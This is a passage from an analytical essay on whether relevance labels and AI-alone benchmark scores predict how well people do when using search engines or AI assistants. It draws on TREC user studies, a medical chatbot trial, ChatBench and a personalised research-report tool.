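In the same study, searchers who obtained a larger share of the relevant articles also had higher instance recall (p < 0.001). This is weak evidence that labels predict what searchers get, because the relationship is close to true by definition. Both measures depended on the assessor's judgment, since an article counted as relevant if it contained at least one instance from the assessor's list.

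### How searchers cope with a poor system

A year later, Turpin and Hersh (2001) tested this again with a different task in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*. According to the summary in *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008), another 24 people looked for short factual answers to six questions, using systems with mean average precision of 0.27 and 0.35. Users of the better system did not answer significantly more questions, even though its score was 30% higher. The experiment had only six questions, so low statistical power could again be the reason.

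Another explanation, which would apply to an experiment of any size, is that people compensate for poor rankings. If an article is at rank 8 when it should be at rank 2, a person who has 20 minutes and instructions to find it will read down to rank 8. The searcher loses perhaps half a minute, but a batch evaluation penalises the poor ranking in full.

*Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment by Smith and Kantor in which 36 people each searched on 12 topics. The engine sometimes worked normally and sometimes secretly left out the best results, starting its list at rank 300. People using the degraded engine found relevant items about as successfully as those using the normal one, but they typed more queries. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that people who need relevant documents can cope with a poor engine by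 searching again, and that people often make do with poorer results. Both habits make it hard to detect the difference between two systems from what people finally find.

Other researchers tried to avoid the problem by constructing result lists whose quality they could control exactly. Al-Maskari and colleagues report two of these studies. In one, Turpin and Scholer gave 30 people lists for 50 topics, with mean average precision ranging from 0.55 to 0.95. Better lists did not significantly shorten the time people took to find one relevant document, and only slightly raised the number they found in five minutes. The task may explain this, because searchers needed only one document and a list that scores 0.55 will often have a relevant one near the top already. Too few topics or too small a gap between the lists is an unlikely explanation.

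In the other study, Allan, Carterette and Lewis gave 33 people 45 topics and asked them to collect facts. People saved more facts as the quality of the result lists rose from 0.50 to 0.80 on the measure used, and again from 0.90 to 0.98, but there was no detectable gain between 0.80 and 0.90.

### Studies in which labels did predict results

Al-Maskari and colleagues thought that earlier experiments had used too few topics and had paid too little attention to how much a system's quality varies between topics. An engine that does well on average can still do badly on a particular topic, such as Cuban sugar. They ran 56 TREC topics through three search engines and, for each topic, called the engine with the highest average precision "good" and the one with the lowest "bad". Mean average precision was 0.20 for the good engines and 0.05 for the bad ones.

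Fifty-six students at the University of Sheffield searched on eight topics each, four with the good engine and four with the bad one, through an interface that hid which engine they were using. For each topic, they read TREC's description and narrative, wrote their own queries and had seven minutes to save as many relevant documents as they could.

| Average per topic | Bad engine | Good engine |
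|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents saved | 2.21 | 3.37 |
| Minutes until the first one | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Queries typed | 4.09 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 2.04 | 2.34 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The row for queries is consistent with people compensating for a bad engine, but this time the extra queries did not eliminate the difference in results. Seven minutes may have been too short, and an average precision of 0.05 is a lot to compensate for.

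The size of the good engine's lead depends on how "relevant documents saved" are counted. The researchers included a document only if the searcher had saved it and TREC's assessors had also labelled it relevant. When they counted everything the searchers had saved, the averages rose to 5.31 for the good engine and 3.96 for the bad one, and the good engine's lead fell from 52% to 34%. The lead was still significant over all 56 topics, but not in most of the smaller groups of topics that the researchers examined. In their discussion, they claim that the relationship exists only for documents that match TREC's labels, which seems too pessimistic given the result for all 56 topics.

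Those two sets of averages also imply that TREC's assessors had judged only about 60% of the searchers' saved documents relevant. TREC counts documents that no assessor read as irrelevant, so some of the rest may have been unread. But the searchers had the assessors' own narrative, so 60% is not a high rate of agreement.

Measures based on assessors' labels predicted searchers' satisfaction less well than the number of relevant documents they saved. Average precision had a correlation of 0.42 with the number saved, but its correlation with satisfaction was only 0.12 and not significant. The share of relevant documents in the first 200 results correlated more strongly with both, at 0.62 and 0.36 respectively. Al-Maskari and colleagues call measures such as satisfaction "noisy" and suggest that many earlier studies found no differences because noise hid them.

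A Google study seems to contradict this, because it found that labels predicted satisfaction well. In *How well does result relevance predict session satisfaction?*, Huffman and Hochster (2007) addressed the complaint that a label on one query ignores most of a search session, in which a person may try several queries before finding an answer or giving up. They tested how well a simple relevance score predicted satisfaction with the whole session, and described the relationship as "surprisingly strong". According to a blog post, *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008), the score used only the first three results for the session's first query. It gave the top result much more weight when the query was navigational, meaning the person wanted a particular website. Adding the number of pages viewed in the session improved the prediction a little.

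Huffman and Hochster used 200 queries from Google's logs. One set of assessors judged the relevance of the top three results for the first query in a session, and a second set judged how satisfied a user would be with the results overall. (Al-Maskari and colleagues describe the work a little differently, with seven participants.) The relevance ratings predicted the satisfaction ratings remarkably well, but nobody asked the people who had typed the queries whether they were satisfied. The study therefore showed that one group of assessors' ratings predicts another group's, not that they predict searchers' own satisfaction. Both groups had to guess the need from the same few words, and where they guessed alike, their ratings would agree whether or not the guess was right.

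Sanderson and colleagues found a third kind of support for labels by asking people which of two result lists they preferred. From lists that 19 systems had submitted to TREC, they chose 79 pairs that were hard to tell apart, with equal numbers of relevant documents in the top ten. About eight paid online workers compared each pair side by side for each specific need, without knowing where the lists came from. One comparison in five was a check in which one list belonged to a different topic, and the researchers excluded everyone who failed a check, which left 296 people. These people generally preferred the systems that scored higher on the test collection's evaluation measures.

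This is better evidence than a correlation over a handful of topics, and it shows that people notice fairly small differences when they can see both lists at once. But the needs were again imaginary. The researchers first gave people only an ambiguous query, hoping they would judge how well a list served all of its possible meanings, which people could not do reliably. In the main experiment, the researchers spelled out one meaning and told each worker to imagine searching for it, so the worker and the TREC assessor judged the lists against the same written need.

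### Asking searchers what was useful

All of these experiments used a standard other than the searcher's own sense of what had helped. In *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2016) had people carry out search tasks in a laboratory and report how useful the results were and how satisfied they felt. Outside assessors labelled the relevance of the results.

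The two kinds of label differed, and a search score based on usefulness labels correlated more strongly with satisfaction than one based on the assessors' relevance labels. Mao, Liu and colleagues later summed up this result in *Understanding and Predicting Usefulness Judgment in Web Search* (2017), calling topical relevance necessary but not sufficient for usefulness. Ruth's case fits the claim that topical relevance is not sufficient, since the timetable was on topic but did not help her. Whether her case also fits the claim that it is necessary depends on whether the topic of late trains is broad enough to include the notice about the lift.

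Some of the advantage for usefulness may come from the study's design. Searchers rated both usefulness and satisfaction, so a searcher in a generous mood would have rated both higher, without affecting the assessors' labels. Comparing the usefulness ratings and the assessors' labels with task success would avoid this problem.

The same study found that outsiders could judge usefulness when they saw more of the context of the search, and that usefulness labels could be generated automatically with some training data. The first result suggests that much of the trouble lies in what assessors get to see. It also agrees with Mizzaro's point that the kind of relevance and the person who judges it are separate matters. An assessor who could see that Ruth had searched for "Eastmere station lift" two minutes earlier would have a fair chance of labelling the timetable useless. But if Ruth had never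 thought about the lift, her search history would not mention it, and the extra context would not help.

The 2017 paper examines what makes a page useful. Its data cover 1,383 pages that 28 students opened in 166 search sessions. Each task was a question the students could answer in about 100 words, such as one on the most common treatments for cancer. While searching, they rated pages from 1 (not useful at all) to 4 (very useful). They gave about 65% of the pages a 1 or left them at 1, the default.

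The correlation between a page's usefulness and its similarity in wording to the query was only 0.056. It was 0.169 for similarity to the task description and 0.335 for similarity to the answer the student eventually wrote. Word overlap is a much cruder measure of topic than an assessor's judgement, so these figures do not show how well assessors would have done. The students had also opened only pages that looked promising, which would have removed many of the obviously off-topic ones and lowered the first correlation. The order still makes sense, because the query contains the least information about what the person needs and the finished answer contains the most.

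The more pages a student had already visited in a session, the less useful the next one also tended to be (a correlation of −0.214). The most useful pages were moderately similar to earlier ones. Pages unlike anything seen before were seldom useful, probably because they were off topic, and pages very similar to an earlier one were not much use either, presumably because they repeated it.

A test collection can't measure this. The simplifying assumptions Voorhees lists include that each document's relevance is independent of the others and that all relevant documents are equally desirable. Under those assumptions, a second copy of the Sunday timetable earns a system the same credit as the first.

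All of these students were working on tasks set by the researchers. Mao and colleagues also report an online experiment by Kim, Teevan and Craswell that asked users, during their searches, whether a result had helped. Users' answers differed from assessors' relevance labels, partly because users can have their own peculiar reasons for searching. The best cut-off for time spent on a page was 38 seconds for predicting that an assessor would call the page relevant, but 87 seconds for predicting that the user would call it helpful. A page that someone read for a minute would therefore usually count as relevant, although the reader was more likely to have found it unhelpful.

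### Why the answers differ

The experiments that compared systems vary in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| Study | Label scores compared | Topics | People | What counted as success | Did the higher score help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh and colleagues | 0.28 and 0.32 | 6 | 24 | Instances on an assessor's list | Not detectably |
| Turpin and Hersh | 0.27 and 0.35 | 6 | 24 | Questions answered | Not detectably |
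| Al-Maskari and colleagues | 0.05 and 0.20 | 56 | 56 | Saved documents that assessors had approved | Yes |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Close, with equal numbers of relevant documents in the top ten | 30 | 296 | Preference between two lists | Yes |

The size of the gap between systems explains much of the conflict. Al-Maskari and colleagues ranked their topics by the better engine's relative lead and examined the 14 where the engines were closest. On those topics, average precision was 0.14 against 0.11, a lead of about 30%, and searchers saved 2.50 relevant documents against 2.32, which was not a significant difference. Turpin and Hersh's systems were also about 30% apart, and those of Hersh and colleagues were closer still. So even the study that most clearly supports labels found no significant benefit to searchers when the gap was about as small as in the earlier studies. When Al-Maskari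 and colleagues doubled the group to 28 topics, with a wider average gap, the difference became significant.

How a study measures people also affects what it finds. Sanderson and colleagues detected a preference between very similar lists because each worker saw both. A searcher who sees only one list has nothing to compare it with and will work around its faults, perhaps without noticing them. An experiment that counts finished answers can therefore miss a difference in quality that shows up as extra queries and lost time.

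Labels can be wrong about many documents and still be used to identify the better engine, provided that both engines' relevant documents fail to help searchers equally often, as the earlier arithmetic on the unmet-need rate showed. Mao's results can therefore fit with the other findings, even though they show that labels are often wrong about what helps a searcher.

That condition can fail when documents repeat one another. Suppose a document labeled "relevant" has a 60% chance of helping, and engine A puts six of them in its top ten while engine B puts in four. If all the documents are different, A provides 3.6 helpful documents on average and B provides 2.4. But if A's six are near copies, the first has a 60% chance of helping and the rest add nothing, so A provides only 0.6 on average, while its label score stays the same. A preference test or a count of different facts would detect this,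 but a count of approved documents would not, because the searcher could save all six copies and get credit for each.

The experiments that favour labels therefore support the claim that when one search engine scores much higher than another, people using it will usually collect more of what the assessors were looking for, and collect it faster. These experiments mostly don't test whether the assessors were looking for the right thing, because they give searchers a need instead of letting them bring their own. Al-Maskari's students read TREC's narrative before searching. With Ruth's topic, they would have read that any document giving the time of the last Sunday train was relevant, saved the timetable, and been counted as successful.

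## Experiments comparing an assistant alone with people using it

A search engine can't do the searcher's task, so the experiments on search could only compare people using a good engine with people using a bad one. Because an assistant can attempt the task itself, researchers can give a model the complete task and record its AI-alone score, then give the same task to people who can use the model. The accuracy of those people's final answers is the user-with-AI score. If users received and used everything the model could work out, the user-with-AI score would be at least as high as the AI-alone score.

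Suppose a researcher gives volunteers a card describing Ruth's Sunday, including her wheelchair, and asks which train she should catch. The correct answer is 20:52, and a model given the whole card gets it right. One volunteer types "last train from Eastmere to Holm on Sunday?" and receives 23:10, because the message left out the wheelchair. Another mentions the wheelchair, but the model's answer doesn't account for the lift. A third gets a good reply that gives the time of the last train before explaining why Ruth can't board it, but copies down the first time mentioned. All three submit 23:10. To find out what went wrong, the researcher has to trace the information from the full task to the user's message, the model's answer and the user's decision.

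### Ten medical scenarios

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomised experiment of this kind, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues. It had 1,298 adult participants in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care. The scenarios included details irrelevant to the diagnosis. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one in which a 20-year-old student develops a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, which is an important clue. He has also just finished stressful exams and shares a flat with six friends, which are red herrings.

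Participants took the role of the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers merged the four lists into an answer key and counted a response as correct if it contained at least one condition from the key.

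The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta, and Command R+ from Cohere, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of the National Health Service (NHS). Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and both questions directly, 60 times per scenario.

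| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

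On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, about 60 percentage points more often than the people using them. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the people with assistants, which implies a control group success rate of no more than about 48%. On the level of care, the control group did not differ detectably from any other group. Participants chose the right level 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

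Bean and colleagues preregistered the human experiment, including the comparison with the control group. They added the tests of the models alone afterwards to help explain the results, so the more widely quoted fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% was not a planned comparison. The fall is too large to be due to chance, but how to interpret it depends on whether the models and the participants were doing the same task.

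### How many conditions each side could name

Participants and directly prompted models answered the same question, which asked for all relevant conditions. Neither group lost marks for wrong conditions, so the scoring favored long lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The article doesn't report this average for the models, but chatbots often write a long list when asked for "all" of something.

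The conversations give a rough idea of how much this could matter. In them, the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions, and 34% of these were in the answer key. If each condition on a list had an independent 34% chance of being in the key, a list of n conditions would contain at least one match with this probability:

1 − 0.66ⁿ

If each listed condition independently had a 34% chance of being correct, the chance that a list included at least one correct condition would be 56% for two conditions and about 95% for seven. A model that listed seven conditions could therefore reach the AI-alone score of 94.9% without being more accurate per condition than it was in conversation. The assumption of independence is crude, and a model that has read the whole scenario should choose better than one that has read half of it. But some of the 60-point fall may come from the length of the lists,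 and the 94.9% score doesn't measure how often the models would have been correct if they had to choose a single diagnosis.

The question about the level of care avoids this problem because only one of its five answers is right. The models averaged 56.3% alone and the participants scored under 44.2%, a gap of at least 12 percentage points. The difference was significant for GPT-4o and Command R+ but not for Llama 3. This gap is a much fairer estimate of the accuracy lost when people use a model, and it is about a fifth of the headline figure. An assistant also has less to add on this question. The 2025 review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reports average accuracies of 57.8% to 70.0% for language models in earlier studies and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople, so the two ranges overlap.

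The length of the lists might have affected the comparison with the control group, since someone who copied several conditions from an NHS page would have had more chances of a match than someone who wrote down a chatbot's main suggestion. The safer finding is that people with an assistant did no better at judging the level of care than people with their usual sources.

### From the patient's card to the final answer

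The table's second row, on the conditions that came up in conversation, makes it possible to split the loss in two. Let a be the share of conversations in which a relevant condition comes up, k the share of those in which the participant goes on to name one, and g the share of the remaining conversations in which the participant names one anyway. The user-with-AI score is then:

U = ak + (1 − a)g

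For GPT-4o, a is 0.657 and U is below 0.345. Even if g were zero, k would be at most 0.345 / 0.657, or about 0.53. So participants included a relevant condition in their answer at most about half the time when the conversation contained one.

These figures suggest that getting participants to keep the relevant conditions GPT-4o mentioned would help more than getting it to mention them more often. If GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition as often in conversation as it did alone, but participants had still kept only half of these conditions, the user-with-AI score would have risen to about 50%. If participants had instead kept every relevant condition that came up, the score would have been at least 66%. The second figure is a little high because the researchers counted any condition the model named, even if a reply named it only to call it unlikely.

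Participants' own lists were barely more accurate than the models' suggestions (38.7% of entries were in the answer key, compared with 34.0%), so they would have done almost as well by picking from the suggestions at random. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about using symptom apps and language models, and found that they tend to let the technology gather and analyse information but put it together and make the final decision themselves. That division of labour is sensible for a doctor, but it means that a layperson who receives two or three possible diagnoses has to do the part that requires medical knowledge.

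Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In a conversation about gallstones, the participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, which might have pointed to the diagnosis. Because the sample is small, the true share of incomplete openings could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

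The models made mistakes of their own. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. Twice, a model gave too much weight to a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and also advised calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line. Participants sometimes made the models' task harder by asking narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one held back information to test the model's suggestions later. But another noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic and steered it to the right conclusion.

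In two conversations about the subarachnoid haemorrhage, people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the main warning signs of this kind of bleed. Bean and colleagues present the pair as inconsistent responses to very similar messages, but the model may have been responding to that difference. It still failed in the other conversation, because it gave reassuring advice when the symptoms were already serious enough to justify asking how the headache had started.

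Adam Mahdi, one of the study's senior authors, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models have the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji divides the causes more evenly between human factors, such as incomplete messages, and model factors, such as narrow or inconsistent replies. But an incomplete message is partly the assistant's failure too. Doctors question their patients because patients don't know which symptoms are important. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), the American Academy of Family Physicians likewise wants chatbots to get better at eliciting facts that patients may not know are relevant.

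### Exam questions on the same conditions

The AI-alone test used the study's own scenarios, but developers usually report results on existing benchmarks. Bean and colleagues therefore searched MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and selected 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned conditions in the study's answer key. For each scenario, they compared each model's accuracy on the related questions with the accuracy of the participants who had used that model.

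With ten scenarios and three models, there were 30 comparisons between a model's exam score and its participants' score for each of the two tasks. The exam score was higher in all 30 for naming conditions and in 26 for choosing the level of care. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the participants using it scored under 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a high exam score on a condition did not mean that people using the model would recognise that condition.

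The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. There were 40 exam questions for pneumonia but only ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage and six for tinnitus, where a single question changes the score by 17 points. Noise that large would hide a moderate correlation. An exam question can also mention gallstones without testing whether someone can recognise them from a patient's description. These exam scores predicted participants' performance poorly, but a larger and better-matched set of questions might have predicted it somewhat better.

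### The same questions for models and people

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) avoided the matching problem by giving people the benchmark questions themselves. They selected 396 questions on elementary, high-school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The main study recruited 650 online workers in the US, who answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. About half tried each question by themselves before consulting the model, and the rest went straight to it. Workers earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. The main study and two pilot studies together produced 7,336 conversations.

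The researchers measured the AI-alone score in two ways. A letter-only prompt makes the model reply with only A, B, C or D, which is how several leaderboards run MMLU. A free-text prompt gives the model the question and the options and lets it reply in any form, and GPT-4o then extracts its choice. The difference is important in mathematics because a model that must answer with one letter cannot work through the problem in its reply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column covers people who went straight to the model.

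| Model and subject | People alone | Model alone, letter-only | Model alone, free text | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high-school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
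| Llama, high-school maths | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Llama, college maths | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

On average, letter-only scores differed from the user-with-AI score by 21 points, and free-text scores differed from it by 10. In eight of the ten rows, people with the model did better than its letter-only score, so the 21 points are not a loss. Most of that difference comes from a test format that understates how well the models perform in a chat. The free-text comparison is a better measure of the effect of adding a person, which can raise or lower the score. People using GPT-4o for mathematics and physics scored 7 to 21 points below the model, while people using Llama on moral scenarios scored 23 points above it.

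The gap between the two models also shrank when people used them. On free-text scores, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models were tested alone, by 9 points among people who went straight to the model, and by 5 points among those who first tried the question themselves. The benchmark ranking therefore held for users, as Voorhees's defence of test collections requires, but the benchmark gap was three to five times as large as the gap among users. When two models are closer to begin with, the difference may be too small to detect. In a pilot with 100 people, Chang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and left the smaller model out of the main study. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) reports a similar narrowing between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger model was better at answering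 from retrieved documents alone, but the gap closed when people worked with the models.

Averages can hide disagreement about individual questions, as they did with TREC's assessors. Chang and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation across questions between the AI-alone free-text score and the user-with-AI score. It was 0.45 for people who went straight to the model and 0.46 for the others. It could not have reached 1, because each question had a limited number of human answers and its user-with-AI score was partly luck. The researchers estimated that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people with the model were as accurate on every question as the model alone. A correlation of 0.45 means that the AI-alone score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between questions. Adding the accuracy of people working alone raised the correlation to 0.55 in one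 group and 0.63 in the other, so how hard people find a question explains some of the remaining variation, but far from all of it.

### How people lose correct answers and repair wrong ones

An AI-alone benchmark assumes that the user enters the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. When Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations in ChatBench, only 34% fit this pattern.

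To see how people ended up with wrong answers, the researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly by itself in all 50 attempts. More than 300 conversations with GPT-4o about such questions ended in a wrong answer. The model had given the correct answer in 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. The correct answer appeared in 23% of the 116 such conversations with Llama. People usually did not copy the question closely in their opening message, and often asked something related but ambiguous, for instance by leaving out a number needed to solve a mathematics problem.

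So most of the loss in ChatBench happened before the model answered, while in the medical study more of it happened afterwards. By the same kind of count, a relevant condition had come up in at least 48% of the failed responses from people using GPT-4o. The tasks probably explain the difference. A person who has four options on the screen and receives a clear answer only has to match that answer to an option. Participants in the medical study had to pick from several suggestions, most of them wrong, without options to guide them.

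ChatBench's interface disabled copy-and-paste, which may have exaggerated the early loss. The researchers wanted to prevent trivial conversations, and they argue that someone with a genuine question usually has it in their head rather than in a document. They add that the free-text score already shows what copying and pasting would achieve. Both arguments are reasonable, but retyping a long mathematics problem is tedious, and a worker may leave out a number to save effort. Ruth's message is incomplete in the same way, but she leaves out the wheelchair because she doesn't know it matters, so being able to paste the full question would help only the worker.

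People also reached correct answers to questions that the model usually got wrong alone. For questions that a model alone answered correctly less than 10% of the time, the model gave the correct answer in nearly half the successful conversations (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama), so the way people asked had helped it. In other conversations, the person rejected the model's wrong answer and chose the right one. This happened more often with Llama because it made more mistakes, which helps explain why people using Llama matched or beat its free-text score in most subjects, while people using GPT-4o mostly scored lower than GPT-4o did on free-text questions alone.

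The ChatBench workers who tried each question alone first provide the most direct evidence of whether the models helped. With a model's assistance, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. In the medical study, people with an assistant did no better than the control group, or did worse. These results are compatible because the ChatBench workers had no other help when they answered alone, while the medical control group could use the whole internet, including the NHS website.

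The user's knowledge also matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge a list of suggestions. They also had more to gain from help with a rare disease than a member of the public has from help with a common one such as a cold. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and say that their results might differ for rare ones.

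Experts can also rely on a model's wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 doctors who made 736 paired decisions about skin problems, some of them after seeing answers from the model that were incorrect by design. The model improved the doctors' accuracy but also led to false reliance. More explanation from the model doesn't necessarily help. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people different aids for checking AI-generated answers. A language model's explanations made them quick but too trusting, and their accuracy suffered. Passages retrieved from the source document also saved time, and people who used them did about as well as people who had the full text.

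### Results with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and ChatBench used models from the same period. Newer models are much more capable, which should raise AI-alone scores. Whether user-with-AI scores rise as much depends partly on whether the models prompt users for missing facts and make their main recommendation hard to overlook.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full medical experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. PubMed's entry for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* listed no replies as of May 2026. The closest design is that of trial NCT07250516, whose registration Syfrah reproduces. The trial randomly assigns laypeople to DeepSeek, a language model from China, or to a search engine, and compares their diagnoses and decisions about care with their own first guesses and with the model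 alone. This would combine the medical study's control group with ChatBench's before-and-after measurement.

Most of the newer medical evidence comes from tests without human users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to the abstract that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduces, the researchers collected 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians, and the service recommended too low a level of care in 52% of the emergencies. Because the cases were prepared, the test doesn't show how much better or worse the service would do in a conversation with a patient, who might omit something. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tests conversations, but with simulated patients, and finds a drop similar to the one in the medical study.

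Outside medicine, *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (November 2026) suggests that the first step remains difficult. In the study, a person or a model instructed an AI system that had to reproduce a visual layout. The results matched the target less closely when a person gave the instructions, and the difference was mostly in the proportions of individual elements. Most models described the whole layout in their first message, while people described it bit by bit. The researchers suggest that everyday language conveys overall structure better than fine proportions. If so, a more capable model would not fully solve the problem, but one that asked for measurements might.

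*AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the medical study, draws the stronger conclusion that language models work best for now as secretaries that summarise and organise known information, and are not ready to be a patient's first point of contact. The medical study's experiment supports the claim about first contact for the models it tested. It included no secretarial tasks, so the claim about those rests on other evidence.

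### Assigned tasks and answer keys

Both experiments measured task success as the researchers had defined it, by giving people a task and checking the result against a key. This avoids the problem with Martin, whose approval of the breathing exercises depended on a false theory about ulcers. But neither study measured user relevance, because nobody had the illness in the scenario or wanted to know the answer to the physics question.

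The card made the task easier for participants in the medical study because they could look up every detail that mattered and only had to recognise which ones to pass on. A real patient may not have noticed that it hurts to look down. Real patients may also be frightened or in pain, which the researchers acknowledge their scenarios leave out. But the card also made the task harder, because real patients can answer questions about their symptoms that no scenario covers. They also care more about the outcome than someone who receives £2.25 for taking part. The true loss could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, also found missing context in a collection of 11,000 real health conversations, so incomplete messages are not just a product of the experiment.

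The answer key limits what any of these scores can show. Suppose the researcher with Ruth's card had forgotten about the lift and written 23:10 in the key. The model alone would score 100%. Nearly every volunteer would copy 23:10 from the model's reply, so the user-with-AI score would be close to 100%. The researcher would find almost no difference between the two scores, even though the answer would leave Ruth at the bottom of the stairs.

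## Studies of people who bring their own questions

A volunteer who holds Ruth's card doesn't have to get home from Eastmere, so they have no reason to notice if the card leaves something out. Some researchers have therefore let people ask their own questions and judge the answers themselves, which comes closest to measuring user relevance. Participants can also explain a low rating in ways no assessor could learn from the typed question, such as that they already knew the paper an answer recommended, or that they wanted code and got an essay.

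The design has drawbacks. Participants' own questions come without an answer key, so the researcher usually can't tell whether an answer was right. Each question belongs to one person, which makes it hard to compare two systems except by averaging over many people. And participants can report only the gaps they notice, so Ruth would have given "23:10" full marks on Saturday.

### A research assistant that scored well without users

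The most detailed study of this kind tests a tool for scientists. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built MyScholarQA, a "deep research" system, which searches the scientific literature and writes a long report with citations. It tries to fit the report to the person who asked, in three steps:

1. The user picks some papers, and a language model infers a profile from them: 25 statements about what the user knows, believes and prefers.
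2. The user asks a question, and the system proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics.
3. The system writes a report that follows the actions the user has approved.

Users can edit or switch off any statement or action, so the researchers get a separate judgment of each one. Most studies collect a single rating of the system's work as a whole.

Balepur and colleagues first evaluated the system offline, without users. They made 291 test cases by taking questions from an existing benchmark for research assistants and pairing each with a set of papers that shared a first author. The papers stood in for a user. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did most of the scoring.

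| Output | What the offline test checked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Statement doesn't contradict the papers it cites | 97.1% |
| Profile | Cited papers support the statement | 97.4% |
| Actions | Judge prefers the personalised list to a generic one | 91–95% |
| Actions | Personalised action doesn't conflict with the question | 72–84% |
| Report | Covers the points a correct answer needs | 91.4% |
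| Report | Citations are accurate | 91.8% |
| Report | Carries out the actions | 83.2% |

The ranges cover the four models the researchers tried for proposing actions. The weakest result is for conflicts, where generic actions did better, at 89% to 94%. Otherwise the system looks good, and its reports beat those of five rival systems on three of five measures. The judge also roughly followed the researchers' instructions. When one researcher rated samples without seeing the judge's verdicts, the two agreed on 82% to 97% of the yes-or-no checks.

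A trial with five students had already given reason for doubt. The students liked about 60% of the actions, whether personalised or generic, while the judge chose the personalised list more than nine times out of ten. The judge was asked which list better matched a profile, and a list can match a person's profile without containing what they want for their current question. The trial was too small to be conclusive, and it used an early version of the system.

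### What 21 researchers disliked

For the main study, Balepur and colleagues hired 21 computer scientists who already used deep research tools. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own, and spent 90 minutes working through the system's output while thinking aloud. They made 1,044 judgements of profile statements, actions, and how reports carried out those actions, and were satisfied in 73% of them.

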